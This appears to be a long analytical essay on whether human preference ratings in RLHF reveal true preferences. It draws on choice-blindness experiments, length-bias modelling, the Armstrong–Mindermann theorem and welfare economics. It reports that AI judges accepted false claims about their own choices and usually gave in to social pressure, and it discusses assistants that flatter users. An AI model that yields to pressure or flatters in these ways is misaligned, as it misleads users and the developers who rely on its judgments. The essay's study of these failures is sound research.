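*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After four of these choices, participants saw only the answer they had rejected, under a heading stating that they had selected it, and were asked to explain why. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness and had earlier found it in people choosing between photographs of faces.

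Wu had language models compare the explanations with both answers. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation still fit the participant's original answer. In 21% it fit the swapped answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell.

People who failed to notice a swap may still have had a stable preference. Many participants evidently remembered what they had liked, and since Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, they might all have made the same choice a second time. The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is also not an error rate for training data, because ordinary rating software stores the choice when the rater makes it. The result is a bigger problem for a developer who asks raters why they chose an answer, because about a fifth of the explanations defended an answer that the person had rejected.

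AI judges had related weaknesses. Wu asked fifteen language models, all older than today's leading ones, to choose between two answers, then calmly and falsely told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the models had given their choice without reasons, four of them accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

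Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable data, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges to avoid excessive agreement may therefore find the same problem in the judges.

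### From instability to exclusion

Even if a developer finds that many choices are unstable, random guesses could not have produced a preference for longer answers, because they split about evenly between the two answers. Excluding the guesses would make the remaining raters' preference for length look stronger. In the earlier example, 73 out of 100 raters chose the longer answer. If 40 of the 100 had guessed, about 20 of them would have chosen it, so about 53 of the other 60 must have preferred it. That is 88%, which supports a reward lead of 2 points instead of 1. Some raters without an opinion may always pick the longer answer as a shortcut, but a repeat test would count their choices as stable.

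Developers still have a good reason to remove unreliable ratings. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, the accuracy of a small model fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. But the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Unreliable ratings may therefore make a reward model rely more on length, even when the errors favor neither long nor short answers.

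Identifying the unreliable raters is harder. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters in half by an inconsistency score, then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority's verdict on whether it was harmful. They report that leaving out inconsistent raters flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. But their appendix gives 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%, plus another 11 that flipped when they kept only the inconsistent half. Together that makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure probably combines the two comparisons.

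The score behind this filter measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to a random selection of that person's ratings. It doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Someone who rates all privacy questions about the same counts as more consistent than someone who finds some of them innocent and others dangerous, even though Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from benign to harmful.

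The filter also raises the average harm rating. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did, so an AI trained on their ratings alone would probably refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the less consistent half as biased toward permissive judgments, but we can't tell which half is right without an independent measure of harm. They found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter excludes a more lenient view rather than an identifiable group. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the raters' role. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that checking whether raters agree makes sense if they report facts, but not if they represent a population with diverse views.

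An alternative is to keep every rater and model the noise by having the reward model estimate how reliable each rater is and how difficult each comparison was. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available but reply that their four categories need different treatments. An answer given without an opinion contains no preference to recover, while a constructed preference is informative as long as the wording stays fixed, and a single noise scale merges the two. This is a good reply because a developer can't use a noise estimate to decide whether to drop a response, reword the question or repair the task.

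Ghafouri and colleagues add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction, as the permissive ratings do. This is less convincing, because a model can allow for some raters being more lenient than others, and the errors lean in one direction only if the score counts it as inconsistent when a rater distinguishes between prompts. They also leave open whether filtering or weighting raters improves the reward model.

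Even a perfect repeat test would pass a rater who picks the flattering answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for a valid preference but not sufficient. Filtering out inconsistent raters can even strengthen the effect of flattery on training. Suppose 30 out of 100 raters always choose the agreeing answer, 20 always choose the correction and 50 guess. The agreeing answer then gets 55% of the choices. Removing the guessers raises its share to 60% and doubles the reward lead for agreement from 0.2 to 0.4 points. The developer would have a cleaner record of what these raters choose, but still wouldn't know whether the flattery misled them.

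## Why ratings alone cannot show that an influence is an error

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 70% of the time, and that answer is 150 words longer than the other. A developer who wants to know how much of its lead comes from length can add a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(q_A - q_B + \lambda\,\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{100}\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of words in an answer, $\lambda$ is the amount that 100 extra words add to the log-odds of winning, and $q$ is a score for everything except length. A 70% win rate means log-odds of 0.85. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the 150 extra words contribute 0.60. Subtracting that leaves 0.25, or a 56% win rate, so the longer answer still wins. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, they contribute 1.05, which leaves −0.20, or 45%, so the shorter answer wins. Some published rankings of AI models correct for length in a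 similar way.

The developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from many pairs, and the estimate will include the effect of any unlabeled extra content. But even an exact value of $\lambda$ wouldn't settle whether to remove the effect of length. The table gives three accounts of the same raters, all with $\lambda$ at 0.4.

| Account of the raters | Real preference for the longer answer | Error toward the longer answer | Predicted choice of the longer answer | Choice without the error |
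|---|---|---|---|---|
| They want length | +0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| They don't care about length | +0.25 | +0.60 | 70% | 56% |
| They dislike length | −0.35 | +1.20 | 70% | 41% |

In the last row, the extra words make the answer worse for the raters by 0.60, but also make them favor it by twice that amount. All three accounts predict the same choices for this pair and every other pair, so collecting more ratings can't show which account is right.

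### Any preference can explain any behavior

This problem also arises with influences other than length and models other than the Bradley–Terry formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person using a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behavior. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the behavior, called the policy $\pi$, and looks for a planner and reward function such that $p(R) = \pi$.

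Their theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Then $p(R) = \pi$ for any $R$. The observer can therefore attribute any wants to the person without contradicting anything the person did.

One could reject such a planner as absurd, since nobody seriously believes that a rater would have made the same choices whatever they wanted. Scientists usually discard absurd hypotheses by preferring simpler ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would rule out such planners. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

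Simplicity favors absurd accounts of what a person wants and how they plan. Any program that generates a planner and a reward function can also generate the person's behavior with one short extra step, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. A few absurd pairs need hardly any code beyond what generates the behavior, so they are among the simplest possible. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner is just a list of what they do. In another, the person wants exactly what they do at each moment and always gets it.

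Simplicity also can't tell a sensible account from its mirror image. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If $p(R) = \pi$, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person who usually rates accurate answers higher may want accurate answers and usually succeed in choosing them, or may want inaccurate answers and usually fail to choose them. Written mathematically, the second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because it adds only two minus signs, one to what the person wants and one to how they choose.

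Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that it has to specify the size of every bias, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple recipe despite a very long search. The problem posed by the reversed account doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the reversed account would be about as simple as the sensible one, however simple that is.

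The proof relies on program length, which depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest program, but they would then have built their assumption into the language. The people in the proof's setting also always act the same way in the same situation, unlike raters, although the researchers note that the setting can imitate randomness. The researchers also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. This makes the result stronger for RLHF, because even unlimited ratings wouldn't help.

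The most important condition is that the observer sees only behavior. In the paper's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but someone who could follow her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right. Raters' explanations are evidence of their reasoning, although in Wu's experiment some people defended an answer they had rejected.

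Some accounts of a rater can still be more plausible than others, but the theorem shows that the reasons for favoring them must come from something other than the rater's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call these missing premises normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational, and compare the result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

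The ordinary Bradley–Terry model already relies on a normative assumption. It assumes that raters are noisy but not systematically mistaken, so anything that consistently moves them counts as something they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too strong, since many human errors are systematic. Whether or not they are right, a developer who leaves the effect of length in the scores relies on a normative assumption just as much as one who removes it.

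### Inconsistent choices don't identify the mistake

Contradictions between people's choices are of limited use for finding errors, even though at least one choice seems to be wrong when people choose differently and only the presentation has changed. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) provides an example. Some students said, for a range of prices, whether they would rather have a coffee mug or the money. Others received the mug first and said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups could go home with the same things, a mug or a sum of money, but the median valuation was $7.12 among sellers and $3.12 among choosers.

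Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that being told you own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much. They point out that this doesn't show whether the owners' valuation of $7.12 is too high or the other students' valuation of $3.12 is too low. No student gave both valuations, so the experiment didn't show that any individual student was inconsistent. But the experimenters assigned the students to groups at random, so the framing probably caused the gap.

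The same authors describe a field experiment in which workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. The time of choosing seems irrelevant to what someone should eat next week, but that doesn't show whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the right choice.

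Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers when they see both side by side, but score the shorter one higher when they see each separately. The comparison may have made them notice details that the short answer lacks, or they may just have been impressed by the length of the long one. The reversal fits both explanations, so the ratings alone cannot show whether choosing the longer answer was an error.

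Some mistakes are easier to establish. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell the same product under different tariffs. We can reasonably assume that customers want to pay less for the same energy, so a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. Someone who asks an AI for a sum and prefers the wrong total has also made a mistake. Tariffs can be ranked by price and totals by arithmetic, without relying on anyone's perceptions, but there is no such independent ranking for length.

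Many economists respond to inconsistent choices by trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen without errors of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that these economists imagine a fully rational agent trapped inside each person. Even someone who rejects that criticism needs a rule for identifying the errors.

### Shared judgments and consistency

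Armstrong and Mindermann base their own suggestion on the fact that people constantly judge each other to be irrational, and often agree on those judgments. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A developer could use these shared judgments by asking a panel whether it is a mistake to prefer an answer because it is longer.

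If nearly everyone said yes, the developer would have some basis for removing the influence of length. But that agreement may depend on who is asked and how. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Other studies they cite found that such judgments vary between cultures and with the order of the questions. The panel's answer would probably depend on whether the developer called the extra words "detail" or "padding". The developer would also need to know how much of the 0.60 was a mistake, which few people could say.

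Another option is to require preferences to be consistent. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that people are good at stating principles of rationality but bad at following them, so developers should rely more on the principles. Their main example is transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People generally accept this principle but still violate it, especially when there are many options. An AI trained to imitate their choices would copy these inconsistencies.

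This is a reasonable argument for repairing contradictory ratings, but it does not apply to most preferences for length. A rater who always chooses the longer answer is transitive, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. The same is true of a rater who always chooses the shorter answer.

Even when a rater's choices form a cycle, transitivity doesn't show which choice to change. Suppose a rater would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Reversing any one of these choices removes the contradiction. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a procedure that skips any question whose answer follows from earlier choices. If the rater compares A with B and B with C first, the procedure ranks A above C without presenting that pair. If the rater starts with B and C and then compares C with A, it ranks B above A, so the ranking depends on the order of the questions.

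Their evidence also relies on the kind of judgment they want developers to rely on less. They compared two ways of generating text from the same language model. One scored better on a measure of coherence and variety, and the other on a measure of similarity to human writing. They count the first method's success as support for using principles because human evaluators found its text more coherent, by 66% to 34%. This may well be a good reason to use the measure of coherence and variety, but it is a reason based on human preference.

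### Ranking only what is never reversed

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank option $x$ above option $y$ only if a person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, in any frame that counts. A frame, which they call an ancillary condition, is a circumstance that may change what a person chooses but doesn't change the options. When the choice depends on the frame, they leave the options unranked, so they don't have to decide which choice is the mistake. If one person valued a mug at $3.12 in one frame and $7.12 in another, Bernheim and Rangel would conclude that it is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to that person.

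They prove that these rankings never form a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are, and that no other rule of this type ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice. Both properties are attractive to a developer who is reluctant to correct people.

The rule has to be adapted for ratings because the Bradley–Terry formula gives every answer some chance of being chosen. A developer could instead require that raters favor the same answer more than half of the time in every frame. If raters favor the longer answer when comparing side by side but the shorter one when scoring separately, the developer draws no conclusion. If they favor the longer answer in every frame, it ranks higher, and the developer has no grounds for removing the effect of length.

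Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the features of an option from the frame in which it is chosen by imagining that someone else makes the choice on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when another person picks it, so color belongs to the car. The moment at which the buyer decides does not carry over to the other person's choice, so it belongs to the frame. By this test, length belongs to the answer, because a long answer takes just as long to read when a developer has selected it. The short and long versions are therefore different answers. Politeness and agreement also belong to the answer, but its position on the rater's screen belongs to the frame.

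Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave out choices that are a poor guide to what is good for the person, but they don't think behavior can settle which ones to leave out. Their example is someone who prefers one option when choosing in the moment and another when choosing ahead of time. Some would say the early choice is free from temptation, and others that only the later choice reflects how the reward really feels. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". A developer who must choose between a rater's quick impression and the same rater's opinion after careful reading faces much the same question.

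### Misunderstanding as the test of a mistake

In a 2016 paper, Bernheim proposed a criterion for leaving choices out. It counts a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available to them, and would have chosen another available option without the misunderstanding.

In Bernheim's example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers the pears as bananas and picks the yellow box because she likes bananas better than apples. Her false memory alone doesn't make the choice a mistake, since she may also like pears better than apples. The choice is a mistake if she would pick the red box after looking inside again. Bernheim's definition of a mistake doesn't mention her true preferences. This avoids circular reasoning, in which economists infer preferences from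 choices that aren't mistaken and identify mistakes by comparing choices with preferences.

The criterion can be used to test whether the influence of length is an error. Suppose a rater picks the longer of two answers because they think it makes six points, when it actually makes three points twice. If they would choose the shorter one after noticing the repetition, their original choice was a mistake. Another rater might notice the repetition from the start and pick the longer answer because they find it helpful, which is not a mistake. Both raters give the same rating, so the developer has to collect something besides ratings, such as the raters' answers to factual questions about what they have read.

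Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the store adds it at the register. They treated the purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim replies that their own survey showed shoppers knew about the tax, so the new tags may have changed how much shoppers thought about the cost without correcting any misunderstanding. Likewise, if raters choose fewer long answers once the screen displays a word count, this doesn't prove that they had misjudged the length before.

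He gives an investment example to show what would be enough to identify an error. One asset starts at $10 and grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth practically the same, so if someone will pay more for one than for the other, their valuations conflict. If that person also fails a test on compound interest, there is a reason to disregard their valuation of the first asset and keep their valuation of the second.

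The criterion still assumes that people are the best judges of their own good once they understand their options. This normative assumption is more widely acceptable than a ruling against length, but it fits paid raters poorly. Bernheim assumes that people choose what they think will benefit themselves. A rater who always picks the longer answer to finish sooner may understand the situation perfectly and benefit from the choice. By this criterion the rater has made no mistake, but the choice doesn't show which answer a user would want.

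### Uncertainty about which frame is right

Bernheim and Rangel's rule often leaves options unranked, and a developer who is training an assistant has to reward one answer or the other. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, propose treating the conflict as uncertainty. They assume that the person has a preference that ought to guide decisions, and that the person's choices reveal it in at least one frame, but that nobody knows which. The decision-maker then gives each frame a weight, which may express how likely it is to be the right one. An option's overall value is

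$$w(x) = \sum_{\theta} \psi(\theta)\, u(x,\theta)$$

where $\psi(\theta)$ is the weight of frame $\theta$ and $u(x,\theta)$ is the value of option $x$ judged by the choices in that frame.

Suppose the longer answer leads by 0.85 when raters see both answers side by side, and the shorter one leads by 0.20 when they see them separately. If the two leads are comparable, the longer answer has the higher weighted average whenever side-by-side ratings get a weight above 0.19. A developer who is fairly confident in separate ratings and gives them a weight of 0.75, leaving 0.25 for side-by-side ratings, should therefore still reward the longer answer.

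The weights don't come from the ratings. Naik and Reck say the weights may be either beliefs based on evidence or philosophical judgments about whose verdict to count. For decision-makers who can't settle on one set of weights, they suggest considering all the plausible sets and choosing the option whose worst result across those sets is best. If every possible set is plausible, this means judging each option by the frame in which it does worst.

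This cautious rule also depends on a choice that the ratings can't settle. Bradley–Terry scores only measure differences, so the developer has to decide where zero is in each frame. If the shorter answer is worth 0 in both frames, the longer one is worth 0.85 or −0.20. Its worst value is below 0, so under the rule the developer should choose the shorter answer. But if the longer answer is worth 0 in both frames, the shorter one is worth −0.85 or 0.20, and the developer should choose the longer answer.

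Weighted averages avoid this problem because they depend only on the differences. But they still require a one-point lead to mean the same thing in each frame, which may not be true if raters are more careful in one of them. Naik and Reck discuss at length how to compare frames and don't claim to have solved the problem.

Their approach also requires that raters consider all of the options within a frame. A rater who skims the long answer and never reaches its best paragraph doesn't meet this condition. Bernheim also thinks that people probably construct their preferences when they choose. If so, there may be no right frame to be uncertain about.

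### Four principles that can't all hold

*Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) explains why these approaches repeatedly run into problems. It identifies four axioms that traditional economics combines. In the paper's notation, $C_\gamma$ is the ranking that a person's choices reveal in context $\gamma$, and $\succeq_\gamma$ is the ranking of what is actually better for the person.

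- **Normative individualism:** $x$ is better than $y$ only if the person would choose $x$ over $y$ in at least one context. If they would choose $x$ in every context, then $x$ is better.
- **Choice context-independence:** the person chooses the same way in every context, so $C_\gamma = C_{\gamma'}$.
- **Normative context-independence:** what is better for the person is the same in every context, so $\succeq_\gamma \,=\, \succeq_{\gamma'}$.
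- **Consumer sovereignty:** whatever the person chooses in a context is better for them in that context, so $C_\gamma = \,\succeq_\gamma$.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result based on four axioms. The axioms can all hold if people always choose the same way. But if their choices differ between two contexts, consumer sovereignty implies that what is better for them differs too, which contradicts normative context-independence. An economist who wants a verdict on such cases has to give up one of the two. The paper concludes that there might be no general way to infer people's true preferences from incoherent choices.

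Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use the axioms to classify five approaches. One is Bernheim and Rangel's rule. Behavioral paternalism, associated with Thaler and Sunstein, aims at what people would choose without cognitive biases. Harrison and Ross measure preferences in a laboratory, where there are fewer distractions, and use them to judge choices made elsewhere. Sugden would protect people's opportunity to choose whatever they like instead of measuring welfare. Kahneman proposed measuring the pleasure and pain people experience. The table applies each approach to answer length.

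| Approach | Applied to answer length | Axioms given up |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Rank answers only when no frame reverses the choice | None, but conflicting choices get no verdict |
| Behavioral paternalism | Train on what raters would choose without a bias toward length | Choice context-independence, consumer sovereignty |
| Laboratory measurement | Correct everyday votes using ratings from a careful study | Choice context-independence, consumer sovereignty |
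| Opportunity | Let users set the length themselves | Choice context-independence, normative context-independence |
| Experienced utility | Measure how users feel when they use the answers | All except normative context-independence |

Naik and Reck also give up consumer sovereignty in their later approach, since they assume a single underlying preference and allow choices in some frames to depart from it.

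The axioms conflict only after someone has decided what counts as context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev define context as anything that affects a choice but is irrelevant to the person's welfare, and they stress that the economist decides what is relevant. They imagine a politician who uses a team of supporters to inflate his visibility on social media, and a voter who is influenced by that visibility. The economist regards the manipulation as a reason not to trust the politician, but the voter might consider it acceptable campaigning. Similarly, a steady preference for longer answers is consistent with all four axioms if the developer regards length as relevant, but the same ratings count as context-dependent choices if the developer regards it as irrelevant.

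Normative individualism still imposes a useful limit on the developer. To rank a short accurate answer above a long inaccurate one, the developer must point to some context in which raters would choose the accurate answer. Comparisons at equal length can provide one. In the earlier example, 62 of 100 raters chose the accurate answer when both were equally long, so the developer can say the correction follows the raters' own choices. But the raters also made choices when the lengths differed, and the developer still has to assume that the equal-length choices are the ones that count.

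## Asking whether an informed rater would still be moved

The most common reason for setting a choice aside is that the person would have chosen differently if they had known the facts and thought clearly. Bernheim's criterion is a narrow version of this idea that covers only people who misunderstood the information available to them. Wider versions also cover people who never had the relevant information. AI companies appeal to a similar idea when they write about what users would endorse on reflection.

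This reason is attractive because it lets a developer overrule a rating on the rater's behalf. The developer can argue that the rater would not have chosen flattery if they had known the facts, without having to argue that flattery is bad. But philosophers and economists have described the informed person in different ways, and their descriptions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same rating.

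### Three versions of the informed person

The economist John Harsanyi gave one of the best-known versions of this test in an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He called the preferences a person's behavior shows their manifest preferences, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, thought as carefully as anyone could and were in the best frame of mind for choosing rationally.

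Harsanyi wanted a moral theory that adds up how well people's preferences are satisfied, but he thought it absurd to give utterly unreasonable preferences the same weight as reasonable ones. Yet he also held that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for that person. He reconciled these two principles by appealing to true preferences. On his view, if someone wants something that is bad for them, that want must conflict with what they prefer at a deeper level. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, even true ones, which requires a separate argument. He admitted that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences, and even more so about their true ones.

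In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by having a person repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it. Brandt called the process cognitive psychotherapy, but only the facts may change the person's desires, not evaluative language, rewards or the prestige of a therapist. He expected it to weaken desires that came from false beliefs, for instance, or from being deprived of something in childhood.

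Peter Railton, another philosopher, made the informed person an adviser to their actual self. Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a collection of Railton's essays, quotes the central thought experiment. We imagine A+, a version of a person, A, with full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and ask A+ "what he would want his nonidealized self A to want". In a 1986 paper, Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

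Railton hoped to show that what is good for a person depends on natural facts, independently of anyone's opinion. If he was right, a developer could discover that a rater had chosen badly, much as a doctor discovers that Lonnie is dehydrated. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that the analysis can hardly achieve all its goals.

### One flattering answer, several verdicts

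Suppose a writer asks an assistant whether her short story is ready to send to a magazine. One answer calls the story gripping and tells her to send it. The other says the middle drags and suggests a cut. The second answer is right, and editors will reject the story as it stands. The writer, who is also the rater here, chooses the praise.

Harsanyi's test seems to favor the criticism, because the writer wants to be published and would see through the praise if she knew the facts. Taken literally, it may favor the praise, because a writer who has all the relevant facts already knows that the middle drags. The criticism is then of no use to her, while the praise is at least pleasant. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) describes the same difficulty with learning in general. A person might have no desire to read if they knew everything, but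 that has no bearing on whether reading is in their interest now.

Railton's version avoids this problem because A+ knows the actual writer lacks the facts, and would normally want her to want the criticism. But A+ also knows how she reacts to criticism. If it would make her give up writing for good, A+ might want her to get the praise today, even though she would be annoyed to find out why.

In Brandt's test, she repeatedly pictures the rejection letters and reminds herself that the assistant praises nearly every story. Her liking for praise may fade, or it may survive, since people can enjoy a compliment from someone who compliments everybody. If it survives, Brandt would count it as rational. Whether she should then choose the praise depends on how strong this desire is compared with her wish to be published.

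The three tests can therefore give different results even when everyone accepts the same facts about the story, the editors and the writer. A developer who says that users "wouldn't want" flattery if they were informed has to specify which informed user they mean.

### Whether anyone could know enough

Some critics doubt that the informed person could do what these theories require. To judge which of several possible lives would be best for you, your informed self has to know what each one is like. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that descriptions wouldn't be enough, because some of this knowledge comes only from experience. But having lived one life can change how you experience another. One possible life might be that of an Amish person who knows little about other ways of living, and someone who has already lived in those other ways can't experience that life as the Amish person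 does.

Sobel considered letting the informed self forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but he doubted that this would produce a reliable judge. In 1995, Connie Rosati raised the related objection that how well someone appreciates a life depends on their character, and there may be no single character that can appreciate every life. For example, a very solitary person and a very sociable one will notice different things about the same crowded house.

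These objections are serious for a theory of what makes a whole life good, but they matter much less for a comparison between two answers. To compare them, the writer needs to know what is wrong with her story and how editors treat such stories, but she doesn't need to live as both a published and an unpublished author. The objections matter more when a developer asks whether people should have assistants that agree with them for years. Someone whose assistant has corrected them every day for a decade may value different things from someone whose assistant has flattered them, and neither can easily judge the other's life from the inside.

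Rosati also asked why the informed person's verdict should have any authority over the actual person's. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. The actual person may not share the concerns of her "Ideal Advisor", or care what the advisor's concerns are. If the writer's informed self has lost all interest in magazines, for example, the actual writer can reasonably ask what this has to do with her.

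Rosati also argues that these accounts identify people with their current motives and leave no room for the question of what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's motives include personal ideals. A writer may enjoy flattery and still want to become someone who can take criticism, and her informed self would have to consider both. This reply works well for raters who have such an ideal, but appealing to it for a rater who doesn't would bring in somebody else's values.

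### How the facts are presented, and who picks them

Another objection applies even to small choices. In a 1988 paper on Brandt, the philosopher David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can be represented in different ways, such as in words or pictures, and that each may affect a person's desires differently. The writer could read a sentence about rejection rates or look at a pile of rejection letters with her name on them. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't solve the problem, because she could just as vividly imagine giving up writing after a harsh review.

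Brandt's ban on evaluative language helps a little. It would stop a researcher from telling raters that an answer is "sycophantic", but allow a note that the answer leaves out a known fault. However, it gives no basis for choosing between two neutral notes that have different effects. A researcher can at least test for such differences by giving different raters the same facts in different forms. If raters turn against the flattering answer in every form, the presentation probably isn't the cause. If they turn against it only after seeing the pile of letters, the researcher has found another frame effect and still doesn't know which frame to trust.

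*Brandt's Instrumentalism* criticizes the repeated exposure itself. It argues that Brandt confuses conditioning, which changes a person's associations, with deliberation, in which a person considers reasons. His test would then separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones instead of rational desires from irrational ones. This matters in practice for training raters. After seeing fifty examples of undeserved praise, raters may become suspicious of all praise, including praise that a good story has earned. The exposure would then have replaced one bias with another.

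Whoever defines the informed person also has a lot of control over the result, because they decide which facts are relevant and which state of mind is best for choosing. The writer will probably choose the criticism if the developer tells her about the faults in her story, but she may choose the praise if she learns that discouraged beginners often quit. Both facts could be true, and a defender of these theories can fairly reply that full information in theory includes both. In practice, a rating screen has room for only a few sentences, so someone still has to pick them. The developer could reduce this control by letting raters ask for the facts they want, or by having people who favor each answer choose an equal number of facts.

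In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic version of this worry, asking why we should correct a person's desires at all if they determine what is good for her. Preferring informed desires would make sense if they better tracked some independent truth about what is good, but these theories were meant to do without such a truth. Sobel, who accepts, despite his earlier criticism, that desires determine a person's good, later answered that people need the facts to want an option as it really is. The writer who chooses the praise may want an honest compliment, which the answer doesn't contain.

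Sobel's answer gives a good reason to correct false beliefs about the options, but much less support for Harsanyi's other conditions. A calm writer and an anxious one can understand both options equally well and still choose differently, so someone who prefers the calm writer's choice needs a further argument for favoring calm.

### The dispute over the inner rational agent

The condition that people reason well raises another problem, because it assumes that good reasoning would give each of them a definite preference. Infante and colleagues attack this assumption in their criticism of preference purification. They imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who chooses cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is, and then SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control.

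SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may have no formula for weighing one against the other. He still feels drawn to whichever item is more prominent, and if reasoning leaves the choice open, he breaks none of its rules by acting on that feeling. A perfect reasoner could behave just like Joe, so Joe's changing choices don't prove that he reasoned badly, even though the position of the cake is a poor reason to prefer it.

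Infante and colleagues conclude that purification requires people to have both an ability to reason and a hidden capacity for stable preferences, which hunger, inattention and other psychological forces obstruct. They describe this as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and argue that psychology doesn't support the idea. Differences in attention explain both of Joe's choices equally well, so calling one of them an error adds nothing to the explanation.

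Hausman, who had defended purification, replied that he didn't need to assume such an agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets. We can then infer that Joe would prefer the fruit, without supposing that an inner agent has reasoned its way to that preference.

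*'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) answered that Joe's regret depends on the situation as much as his choice does. He regrets the cake when he isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline in the mirror. If he had brought only enough money for the fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. Joe values his health, but he also values small pleasures and a little spontaneity. Asking him which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

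This answer is strong when a person is balancing things they really value, but much weaker when they have a fact wrong. If the writer knew the praise was unreliable and chose it to cheer herself up, her regret after a rejection is like Joe's regret in front of the mirror. If she believed the praise, she was mistaken about the story, and we can say that without a theory of her true self.

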